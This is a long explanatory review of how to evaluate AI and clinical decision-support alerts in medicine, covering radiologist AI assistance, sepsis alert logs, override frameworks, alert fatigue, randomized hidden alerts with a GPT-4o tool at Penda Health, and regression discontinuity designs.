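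Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, covering 324 patients and 15 possible findings. One group of 107 radiologists judged 30 patients with AI and a different 30 without it, while the other 33 judged the same 60 patients with and without it. All the radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100. If a radiologist says 30 and the reference probability is 10, the error is 20 points. Yu and colleagues defined the effect of AI as the error without it minus the error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

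The average effect across all findings was close to zero. Individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, compared with unaided errors of about 6 to 14 points. When judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, they ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of this spread is measurement error, because each radiologist judged a limited number of patients. After correction for that error, the half who benefited more still gained an average of 0.47 points, while the other half lost an average of 0.36.

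Years of experience, specializing in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit. Unaided skill didn't either, once the researchers had dealt with regression to the mean by split sampling, which means measuring a radiologist's unaided error on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit much more, and each additional point of unaided error went with about 0.3 points of extra benefit. With separate patients, the relationship was no longer significant. Povyakalo and colleagues had measured ability and impact on the same films, so split sampling would be a good test of their result.

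The AI's accuracy on each case was more informative. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference probability, AI reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When the prediction was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points. Again, the average effect was near zero even though AI helped on some cases and hurt on others.

AI predictions that were 20 to 60 points too low still improved the radiologists' estimates on average, while predictions too high by the same amount made them worse. The low predictions may have corrected a tendency to overestimate, but Yu and colleagues caution against using these results to infer how radiologists used the advice. The pattern also differed between findings, with less accurate predictions associated with better effects for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation.

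Yu and colleagues found that experience had little value in predicting the overall effect of advice on a radiologist. The planted-error study of mammograms and the small study of brain aneurysms looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong, and found that it misled inexperienced readers more. These findings may be compatible, because inexperienced radiologists could lose more from wrong advice but also gain more from right advice, making the average effect the same as for experienced radiologists.

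Because there is no reliable predictor of how a radiologist will respond to the AI, Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response on a representative set of patients before deciding who should use it. A hospital that also wants to know whether its weaker readers benefit more would have to measure all its readers' unaided skill on a separate set of patients.

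## What alert logs in the health record can show

Taylor's readers judged every film twice, once with prompts and once without. Hospitals can't usually repeat decisions about real patients, but their electronic health records log alerts automatically. A log can cover years of ordinary work by thousands of clinicians, none of whom had to join an experiment. It shows what they did after an alert, but not what they would have done without it.

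### Linking an alert to treatment

A typical log has one row per alert. For a sepsis alert in an emergency department, the row might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert fired | 14:15 |
| Appeared to | Nurse at 14:32, physician at 14:50 |
| Response | Physician dismissed it at 14:50 |
| Stated reason | "Will reassess" |
| Time on screen | 4 seconds |

Orders for drugs and tests are in other tables, so an analyst has to match them to the alert by patient and time. Suppose this physician orders antibiotics at 15:20. If the analyst counts orders within an hour of the alert firing, this one is five minutes too late. If the hour starts when the physician saw the alert, the order counts. Both rules are reasonable, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the results.

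The time an alert stays on screen is also an ambiguous sign of whether the clinician read it. In four seconds, a physician who knows the patient could read one line and decide, or could close the window without reading it. An alert may stay open longer only because a phone call interrupted the physician.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a response. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, which covers 96 alerts about preventive care and chronic disease, counts only actions such as placing an order, documenting a diagnosis or opening an order set (a prepared group of orders). It does not count acknowledging, deferring or dismissing the alert. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) treated a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the order set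 it offered.

Neither definition counts care that clinicians order after dismissing a reminder. Suppose they accept 20 of 100 reminders and order the recommended care for 15 of those patients. They dismiss the other 80 reminders but order the same care by their usual route for 30 of those patients. The acceptance rate is 20%, although clinicians ordered the recommended care for 45 patients.

Some alerts don't require a response. *A System to Monitor and Improve Medication Safety* (McCoy 2008) describes a hospital system for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can make ordinary drug doses dangerous. Its passive alerts were lines of text in the ordering software and on ward-round reports. Other alerts interrupted clinicians as they finished entering orders and required them to respond, for example by changing or stopping the drug. For the passive alerts,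 later orders are the only evidence of a response.

### Faster antibiotics after a confirmed alert

The logs from TREWS, a sepsis alert system, are unusually informative because it asks physicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. It marks the patient with an icon and doesn't interrupt anyone. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) analysed its use at five hospitals over two years, with sepsis cases identified afterwards from the health records. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

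| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 9,805 | 459,614 | 469,419 |
| Alert fired | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Clinician evaluated the alert | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |

Clinicians evaluated 73% of the alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. The confirmation rate was 38% overall, 71% for patients with sepsis and about 25% for the others, so clinicians were not confirming every alert automatically. Still, about half of their confirmations were for patients who did not meet the retrospective criteria for sepsis.

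Henry and colleagues then measured the time from alert to antibiotic order in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. The median time was 1.85 hours shorter (95% interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. This difference is adjusted for patient, clinician and ward characteristics.

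The alert may not have caused the difference of nearly two hours, because a clinician's response probably depends on what they already suspect, as with the nurses' answers to COMPOSER. Suppose an alert has no effect. Physicians already suspect sepsis in 60 of 100 flagged patients, so they confirm those alerts and order antibiotics an hour later. They dismiss the other 40 alerts and order antibiotics after three hours, when new test results change their minds. Antibiotics come two hours sooner after a confirmed alert than after a dismissed one, but all 100 patients would have received them just as soon without the alert.

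The TREWS data suggest that confirmed alerts were concentrated among patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize. Clinicians promptly evaluated alerts for 2,463 patients with sepsis who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics, and dismissed 712 of those alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis. The adjustment accounts for recorded symptoms but can't account for how ill the patient looked or what the physician already suspected.

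Every patient in the comparison group also had an alert, so the analysis doesn't compare care with and without TREWS. The group also includes patients whose physicians had just recorded that sepsis was absent and so had little reason to order antibiotics quickly. Henry and colleagues also compared alerts that clinicians evaluated within three hours, whatever their answer, with those they did not evaluate in that time, and found a smaller difference of 1.12 hours (0.87 to 1.30). Even this difference may partly reflect who was free to respond, since a physician with time to evaluate an alert probably also has time to write an order.

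The sequence of events also matters. The analysis measured time from the alert to the antibiotic order, so a physician could order antibiotics before confirming the alert. If a physician orders antibiotics at 14:20 and confirms the alert at 15:00 while completing the notes, the case counts as prompt confirmation followed by fast treatment. An analyst with the time stamps could at least separate these cases from those in which confirmation came first.

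Some biases exaggerate the alert's benefit, but excluding patients who received no antibiotics within 24 hours may understate it. The exclusion removes some of the longest delays, and many of these may have followed dismissed alerts. The alert may well have saved time, but this analysis can't show how much.

### Judging the alert and the response separately

An override may be a clinician's mistake or a sensible reaction to a bad alert. To distinguish these, McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, proposed judging the alert and the response separately. The four combinations are:

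| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | Success | Non-adherence |
| Inappropriate alert | Justifiable override | Unintended adverse consequence |

Suppose an alert warns that a drug is dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing, but the abnormal result is a laboratory error. A physician who notices the error and continues the drug has justifiably overridden the alert. If she instead stops a drug the patient needs, the alert has had an unintended adverse consequence.

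Filling in this table requires expert review as well as the log. Reviewers have to read the patient's chart and decide whether the alert should have appeared, whether it called for action and, if so, how urgently. They can then compare their judgement with what the clinician did.

McCoy and colleagues tested the framework on the kidney-injury alerts. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, reviewers examined 487 alerts and judged 391 appropriate, a false-positive rate of 20%. Clinicians had initially overridden 400 alerts, or 82%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that most of the alerts and most of the responses were appropriate, although HealthExec's headline was "High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success".

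The two descriptions can be reconciled if some overrides of appropriate alerts weren't errors. Only 96 alerts were inappropriate, so at least 304 of the 400 overrides were of appropriate alerts. An alert can be appropriate without requiring immediate action, and clinicians may change their decision after an initial override. After the interrupting kidney alerts went live, clinicians initially deferred 78.1% of them, but in 54% of those cases they later changed or stopped the drug. An analyst who looked only at the first click would count all of these deferrals as failures.

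McCoy's *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* describes a related attempt to improve responses to alerts. A clinical pharmacist monitored patients daily and intervened when necessary, but drug changes came no faster than for patients who had only the existing alerts and usual care. There may have been few harmful delays to prevent, or clinicians may have treated the pharmacist's advice much as they treated the alerts.

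Expert review is also uncertain. The reviewers agreed on whether the alert was appropriate in 85% of cases and settled the remaining 73 or so by discussion. If each reviewer had approved about 80% of the alerts before discussion, they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance, so kappa would be about 0.53. They would also both have rejected about 61 alerts, so the false-positive rate could have been anywhere from about 13% to 28%, depending on how they settled the disputed cases. A hospital should therefore report the reviewers' separate judgements as well as their consensus.

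The framework also doesn't measure reliance, because it counts a success whenever a clinician changed the dose appropriately after an appropriate alert, even if she was about to change it anyway.

### Repeated alerts and alert fatigue

Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding because they see too many alerts. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may be too overloaded to pick out the useful alerts, or they may become desensitized to an alert they have seen many times.

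In one study, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders, and clinicians as a group accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. For the typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same alert for the same patient within a year.

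Clinicians accepted reminders at a 30% lower rate for each additional reminder they received per visit, after adjustment for other factors. The rate was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative reductions, so a 30% drop from an acceptance rate of 20% would leave 14%. The number of visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. Ancker and colleagues conclude that complex work and uninformative alerts cause fatigue, but workload itself does not.

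But overriding an alert can also cause it to repeat. Suppose two clinicians each see a patient four times in a year, and a vaccine reminder appears at every visit until the patient is vaccinated. One clinician accepts it at the first visit, so she has one reminder, an acceptance rate of 100% and no repeats. The other waits until the fourth visit, so he has four reminders, an acceptance rate of 25% and three repeats. This difference could arise even if neither is tired of alerts. Unresolved reminders also accumulate, which could partly explain why acceptance is lower when there are more reminders per visit.

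Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders are similarly ambiguous. When they overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first one. This could be habit, but it could also be that the reason for the first override still applied, as when a patient continues to refuse a vaccine.

In the TREWS analysis, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This is some evidence of overload, and it doesn't depend on repeated alerts for the same patient. But units with many alerts may also have sicker patients, which Henry and colleagues could only partly adjust for.

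Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization, but they could follow only six new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients. This was probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. They also cite a study in which the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitization may depend on the kind of alert. It may also be hard to detect in clinicians who were already receiving thousands of alerts a year.

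None of this shows whether the overrides were harmful. Ancker and colleagues had well over a million alerts, too many to review individually as McCoy's reviewers did. Reducing repeated alerts is still worth testing, because it could save clinicians time even if they miss nothing important now.

### Overrides as training data

Overrides might also help developers improve the recommendations. *Learning from Disagreement* treats overrides as expert preferences and proposes using them for preference learning, a method developers already use to train language models on people's choices between two answers.

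Its main example is a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug for heart failure. An experienced physician checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner overrides because he has never started this drug himself, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Counting these as two votes for the drug and one against would misrepresent all but the first decision. The proposal therefore sorts overrides into five types:

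| Type of override | Example | Evidence against the treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient reports not taking existing medication, which is not in the chart | Possibly, for patients like this |
| Judgement | The patient's potassium is too high | Yes |
| Workflow | There is no time to discuss it at this visit | No |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | No |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug | No |

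Clinicians don't record the type, so software has to infer it from their past decisions, what they did instead and any reason they gave. The proposal also gives more weight to clinicians with greater skill in the relevant field. If $r$ is the recommended treatment and $a$ is the clinician's alternative, the model's probability that the clinician prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(a) - R(r)]}} \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

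Here $R$ is the estimated value of each treatment for that patient and setting, and $\kappa$ is the clinician's skill from 0 to 1. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0.2, $\beta_1$ is 2 and the better treatment is worth one unit more. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 would choose it 88% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 would choose it 65% of the time. The less skilled clinician's choice is therefore weaker evidence about which treatment is better.

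This weighting is meant to prevent "suppression bias", in which a system learns to stop making good recommendations because many clinicians lack the skill to follow them. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians have a skill of 0.2 and override a good recommendation, while the other 15 have a skill of 0.9 and accept it. With equal votes, the overrides win 35 to 15. Weighting each vote by $\beta$ changes the result to 30 to 21 in favor of accepting.

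But the weights depend on accurate estimates of skill, which the system bases partly on how well its current model predicts each clinician's choices. If the model initially treats the majority's choices as correct, it will predict the 15 experts badly, and the system may rate them as unskilled. *Learning from Disagreement* acknowledges this circularity. It proposes taking initial estimates from credentials and experience, and rejecting a finished model if the treatments it recommends are associated with worse patient outcomes. That check requires causal methods too, because patients whose clinicians override a recommendation may differ from the rest.

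An override is useful evidence only if the clinician considered the recommendation and had the skill to judge it, and the log records what the clinician did instead. The system must also keep making the recommendation occasionally. If it stops, the override rate will fall, which will look like progress, but clinicians will no longer be able to accept the recommendation, so nobody will find out if dropping it was a mistake.

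The proposal is designed for chronic disease, where the same clinicians make similar decisions hundreds of times and can see the results months later. It describes acute alerts, including sepsis scores, as one-off decisions with little context. It presents no test of the method, so it is still unknown whether software can reliably distinguish a lack of skill from well-founded disagreement.

### Decisions that leave no trace in the log

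A clinician can act on an alert without recording a response to it. In TREWS, a physician could notice the icon, examine the patient and order antibiotics without recording an evaluation. The timing analysis would put that patient in the comparison group, even though the alert had worked as intended. A nurse might also see the icon and tell the physician. These cases would make the alert seem less useful than it was.

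The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are also unreliable, because when clinicians must choose one before they can continue, some will choose whichever is quickest. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, includes separate criteria for judging the alert and the override, and sorts free-text reasons into categories. Reviewers can check some reasons against the chart. If a physician writes that the patient has taken the drug safely before, the chart should show an earlier prescription. "Benefit outweighs risk" is much harder to verify. A hospital could also change the order of the menu of reasons for a month. If the most common choice changes too, many clinicians are probably choosing whichever reason is easiest to select.

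Clinicians may also have acted before the alert. A physician who has already ordered antibiotics may dismiss a sepsis alert because it is redundant, but in the log this looks like a rejection. Excluding patients treated before the alert is sensible when studying how alerts affect treatment, but it can greatly reduce the sample. The TREWS timing analysis included 3,775 of the 8,033 patients with sepsis who had an alert, although earlier antibiotics were only one reason for exclusion.

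Alert logs leave out patients who had no alert. TREWS fired no alert for 1,772 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis, and Henry and colleagues could count these patients only because they also looked for sepsis in the health records. But those records don't show whether the lack of an alert reassured any clinicians.

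## Estimating what an alert changed

A hospital can estimate what clinicians would have done on average without an alert, which logs don't record, by hiding some alerts at random. The software still computes and logs every alert, including the hidden ones. Patients whose alerts are shown and patients whose alerts are hidden then differ only by chance in how ill they are and in what their physicians already suspect. Any difference in treatment larger than chance would explain must come from showing the alert.

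Patients have to be assigned to the groups at random. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* instead divides 2,906 ward patients with a high-risk alert by whether clinicians reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. The rate of cardiac arrest was 1.06% among the 1,409 patients whose clinicians responded and 2.07% among the rest, or about 15 arrests against 31. Both groups had the alert, so this comparison, like the TREWS timing analysis, doesn't compare care with and without it. Dividing patients this way also seems to favour the first group, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would be counted in the second.

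### Four kinds of patient

Suppose a hospital shows half of its sepsis alerts and hides the other half. Physicians give antibiotics to 55% of patients whose alert they can see and 30% of those whose alert is hidden. Every flagged patient belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | If the alert is shown | If the alert is hidden | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated either way | Antibiotics | Antibiotics | 0–30% |
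| Treated only if the alert is shown | Antibiotics | None | 25–55% |
| Treated only if the alert is hidden | None | Antibiotics | 0–30% |
| Treated neither way | None | None | 15–45% |

The 55% is the sum of the first two rows, and the 30% is the sum of the first and third. Their difference is the second row minus the third, just as the net effect of mammography prompts was aided readings minus hindered ones. If 30% of patients would get antibiotics either way, the alert caused treatment in 25% and prevented it in none. If no patient would get them either way, the alert caused treatment in 55% and prevented it in 30%. The share of decisions that depended on the alert could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 85%.

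If $p_1$ is the treatment rate with alerts shown and $p_0$ the rate with alerts hidden, the limits for the second group are

$$\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0) \ \le\ \text{share treated only if shown} \ \le\ \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)$$

A larger experiment would measure the two rates more precisely, but it wouldn't bring these limits closer together.

One way to narrow them is to assume that an alert never prevents treatment. The third group is then empty and the second is exactly 25%. The assumption is often plausible but not certain. A physician who was about to give antibiotics might see the alert, follow its advice to check lactate first, and decide to wait when the result is normal.

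Information recorded before the alert can narrow the limits without that assumption. Suppose half of the flagged patients already have a raised lactate:

| | Treated, alert shown | Treated, alert hidden | Treated only if shown | Treated only if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate | 90% | 60% | 30–40% | 0–10% |
| Normal lactate | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| All | 55% | 30% | 25–30% | 0–5% |

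The overall rates are the same as before, but now the alert could have prevented treatment in at most 5% of patients. Recording the physician's intention just before the software decides whether to show the alert might narrow the limits further, although asking her can change how she responds.

Even then, nobody observes the alert's effect on a particular patient. Once the physician has seen the alert, she can't make the same decision again without having seen it, and by the next day the patient's condition will have changed. The experiment provides only a probability. Of every 100 patients with raised lactate, 90 get antibiotics when the alert is shown, 30 to 40 of them because of the alert, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of the 90 is between 33% and 44%. A patient with normal lactate who got antibiotics after an alert almost certainly got them because of it, but that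 conclusion comes from other patients with normal lactate, none of whom got antibiotics when the alert was hidden.

The same experiment can show whether the changes helped. Suppose 10% of flagged patients die with alerts hidden and 9% die with alerts shown, a difference of one percentage point. If the alert affects deaths only through antibiotics and never leads clinicians to withhold them, the whole difference comes from the 25% of patients whose treatment changed, and their risk of death fell by an average of $1/0.25$, or 4 percentage points. This calculation overstates the benefit of antibiotics if the alert also prompts fluids or closer observation that save lives.

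### When one patient's alert affects another

Random hiding can give a misleading answer if patients compete for the same staff. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, model a service with limited capacity, in which an alert makes a request for help more likely. In their example, people have a 10% chance of requesting the service without an alert and a 60% chance with one. Suppose these are 100 ward patients, software flags 40 of them, and a specialist team can see only ten, chosen at random from the requests. On average:

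| | Requests | Flagged patients seen, alert shown | Flagged patients seen, alert hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts shown | 10 | – | 10% |
| Half of alerts shown | 20 | 30% | 5% |
| All alerts shown | 30 | 20% | – |

A hospital that hid half the alerts would find that flagged patients were 25 percentage points more likely to be seen by the team when their alert was visible. But turning on every alert would raise a flagged patient's chance of being seen by only 10 points, from 10% to 20%. The experiment overstates the alert's effect because patients with visible alerts take places from those whose alerts are hidden. Turning on every alert would also reduce the 60 unflagged patients' chance of being seen from 10% to about 3%.

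Randomizing whole wards avoids much of this problem, since patients on different wards compete less. Randomizing clinicians addresses a different problem, that a clinician who sees alerts for some patients may treat her other patients differently. Both approaches leave far fewer independent units to compare than randomizing patients would.

### Hidden alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, ran an experiment of this kind. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool tested, AI Consult, sends the clinicians' notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o at several points in each visit. It displays a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the plan,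 which triggers another check, or keep it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with visits to 49 who did not, nearly 40,000 visits in all. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic. For the whole control group, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and logging its responses without displaying them.

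Penda's main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was red. This share started at 35–40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Showing the alerts therefore made almost no difference at first, even though most visits did not end in red. The later fall was not part of a general improvement, because it didn't happen in the control group. Neither finding would be visible in an ordinary log, which has no hidden alerts for comparison.

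The 20-point difference includes the effects of more than the pop-ups. During the first month, Penda made the tool faster because slow responses often arrived too late to be useful. It then appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues and sent each user their own left-in-red rate, ranked against their peers. Clinicians who know that managers track this rate also have a reason to clear red alerts, perhaps just by adding a sentence to the notes. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

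The colours were somewhat related to the quality of diagnosis. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the corresponding figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so clearing a red alert about tests is weak evidence that the clinician chose the right ones.

The difference is also a net figure. Between 20% and 40% of visits would have ended in red only without the tool, and up to 20% would have ended in red only with it. There may be some visits in the second group, because a clinician who follows one suggestion may set off the next alert. One clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

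Clinicians also seem to have learned from earlier alerts and changed their decisions about later patients before any new alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among the tool's users, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues report that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 32% in visits with a red alert for diagnosis, compared with 16% in all visits. Comparing only the visits with red alerts is risky, though. If users had learned to avoid the most common mistakes, their visits that still triggered an alert were different from the visits that triggered a hidden alert in the other group.

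The comparison of all visits doesn't have this problem. After the first month, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. But the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, so fuller notes may have made the same care look better. They also agreed with each other only modestly (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

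Hidden alerts can also be matched to individual cases to show what the software would have advised. Staff filed five safety reports about patients in the control group, and in three of them AI Consult had raised red alerts that the clinician could not see. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. Korom and colleagues conclude that visible alerts might have prevented the lapses if clinicians had followed them. But in three reports from the group with visible alerts, clinicians either did not see the alerts or did not heed them, and one of those patients, an infant, died. Hidden alerts therefore cannot show whether a clinician would have acted on them.

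These deaths show why hiding alerts at random needs an ethical justification. It is easiest to defend while a hospital doesn't know whether showing the alerts helps, and an independent committee should be able to stop the experiment once that becomes clear. A hospital could also keep showing any kind of alert that its clinicians are unwilling to hide.

### A trial of the same tool with patient outcomes

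*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an almost identical version of AI Consult by randomizing 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

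After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points towards fewer failures with the tool. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the actual count was slightly higher with the tool.

The raw and adjusted results can disagree because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool's group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter everywhere, from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If two-thirds of the tool's patients but only one-third of the control patients attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.25% with the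 tool and 2% without it. Adjusting for clinic is sensible, but the apparent benefit then depends on a statistical model, and the interval still includes no effect.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

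A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74, 95% interval 1.28 to 2.36). The result for the treatment plan was similar (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of better care, but more specific measures support that conclusion less. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, in malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. The panel judged the recorded plan, and the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote rather than in the care they gave. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which suggests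 that some prescriptions changed too.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified, so at least 48% of all responses were judged unjustified even though the clinician had followed the alert fully or partly.

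These figures don't show how often the alerts changed anything. The researchers disabled AI Consult in the control group and don't report generating hidden alerts there, so there is no estimate of how often clinicians would have taken the same steps anyway. In the 2025 study, 45–50% of visits without the tool started in red but only about 40% ended that way, so clinicians were resolving some problems without a visible alert. Because the tool reads only the record, researchers could still run it on the control group's notes if the system saved them as they stood at each stage of the visit.

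The control group may not have been fully unaided either. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier rollout ended, and its eligibility rules did not exclude clinicians who had just used AI Consult for up to eleven weeks. If control clinicians kept habits they had learned from the tool, the trial would underestimate its effect on clinicians who have never used it.

### Patients just above and just below the threshold

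A hospital that won't hide any alerts can still use the alert's threshold to make a comparison. If an alert fires at a score of 65, patients who score 64.8 and 65.2 are almost equally ill, but only the second triggers it. A regression discontinuity design fits one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it. The gap between the lines at the threshold estimates the effect of the alert:

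$$\text{effect at } 65 = \lim_{s \downarrow 65} E(Y \mid S = s) - \lim_{s \uparrow 65} E(Y \mid S = s)$$

Here $S$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome. The method doesn't require random assignment, but it estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold. A patient who scores 90 may be so obviously ill that the alert has no effect.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design on four medical units at Stanford Hospital. Epic's deterioration index scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, the nurse and physician received an alert to meet and work through a checklist. The outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

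At the threshold score of 65, the alert was associated with 10.4 percentage points fewer escalations (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1 fewer). The study included 9,938 patients, but this estimate comes from the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold. The result was similar with a slightly narrower band, but the interval included zero when the band extended more than nine points either side. The researchers also ran the analysis on patients whose scores no clinician had seen, where there should be no effect, and found no significant difference (2.7 percentage points more escalations, 95% interval 3.7 fewer to 9.1 more).

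Most escalations are decisions by staff, so a physician already at the bedside because of the alert may see no need to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is no better. Deaths in hospital would be a clearer sign of benefit, but the estimated effect on them was close to zero and very imprecise (a reduction of 0.4 points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.4 to an increase of 5.6).

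The deterioration index is also a fairly weak predictor. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters, and the index did worse than NEWS, a score that staff can work out by hand. At its high-risk threshold, the index typically gave only an hour's warning. The meeting and checklist may therefore have mattered more than the prediction, and Gallo and colleagues say they evaluated the package as a whole.

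### When the alert changes later scores

A patient can have hundreds of scores during a stay, so the analyst has to choose which one to compare with the threshold. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's maximum score before any escalation. The maximum correctly identifies who had an alert, but it can depend on scores recorded after an earlier alert changed the patient's care. Gallo and colleagues acknowledged this, and Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, works out how it could affect the estimate.

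In Hait's model, each patient has two scores between −1 and 1, and an alert fires when a score reaches 0. Without an alert, the risk of a bad outcome is 40% plus 20 percentage points times the second score. An alert after either score lowers that risk by four percentage points. Suppose an alert after the first score also lowers the second score by 1.

Patients whose maximum score is just below 0 have had no alert. In half of them, the first score is near 0 and the second averages −0.5. In the other half, the second score is near 0. The second score therefore averages −0.25 across the whole group, and the group's risk is 35%.

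Patients whose maximum score is just above the threshold of 0 include everyone whose first score just reached it. Without the alert, these patients' second scores would have averaged 0 and could have been as high as 1, far above the threshold. The alert kept their second scores below 0, so the first score remained the maximum. The others in this group had a second score just above 0. The risk would therefore have been 40% without an alert, and the alert reduced it to 36%.

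The alert lowered risk by four percentage points for every patient who had one, but the comparison gives a risk of 36% above the threshold and 35% below it, an apparent increase of one point. The benefit doesn't show because the alert also moved sicker patients into the group just above the threshold.

In this version, 50% more patients fall just above the threshold than just below it, which a standard test for bunching could detect. The error is harder to detect in Hait's main example, where an alert lowers the second score by 1 in half of the patients and raises it by 1 in the other half, as might happen if closer monitoring recorded worse vital signs. The estimate is wrong by the same five points, but the numbers of patients just above and just below the threshold are equal. Collecting more data or using a narrower band doesn't remove the error.

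This is a mathematical model, not a reanalysis of the Stanford data. Hait says the paper does not assess any published clinical study or show that feedback in both directions occurs in any real system. The example also assumes a very large shift, half the whole scale. If the alert lowers every later score by half that amount, the four-point fall appears as a two-point fall.

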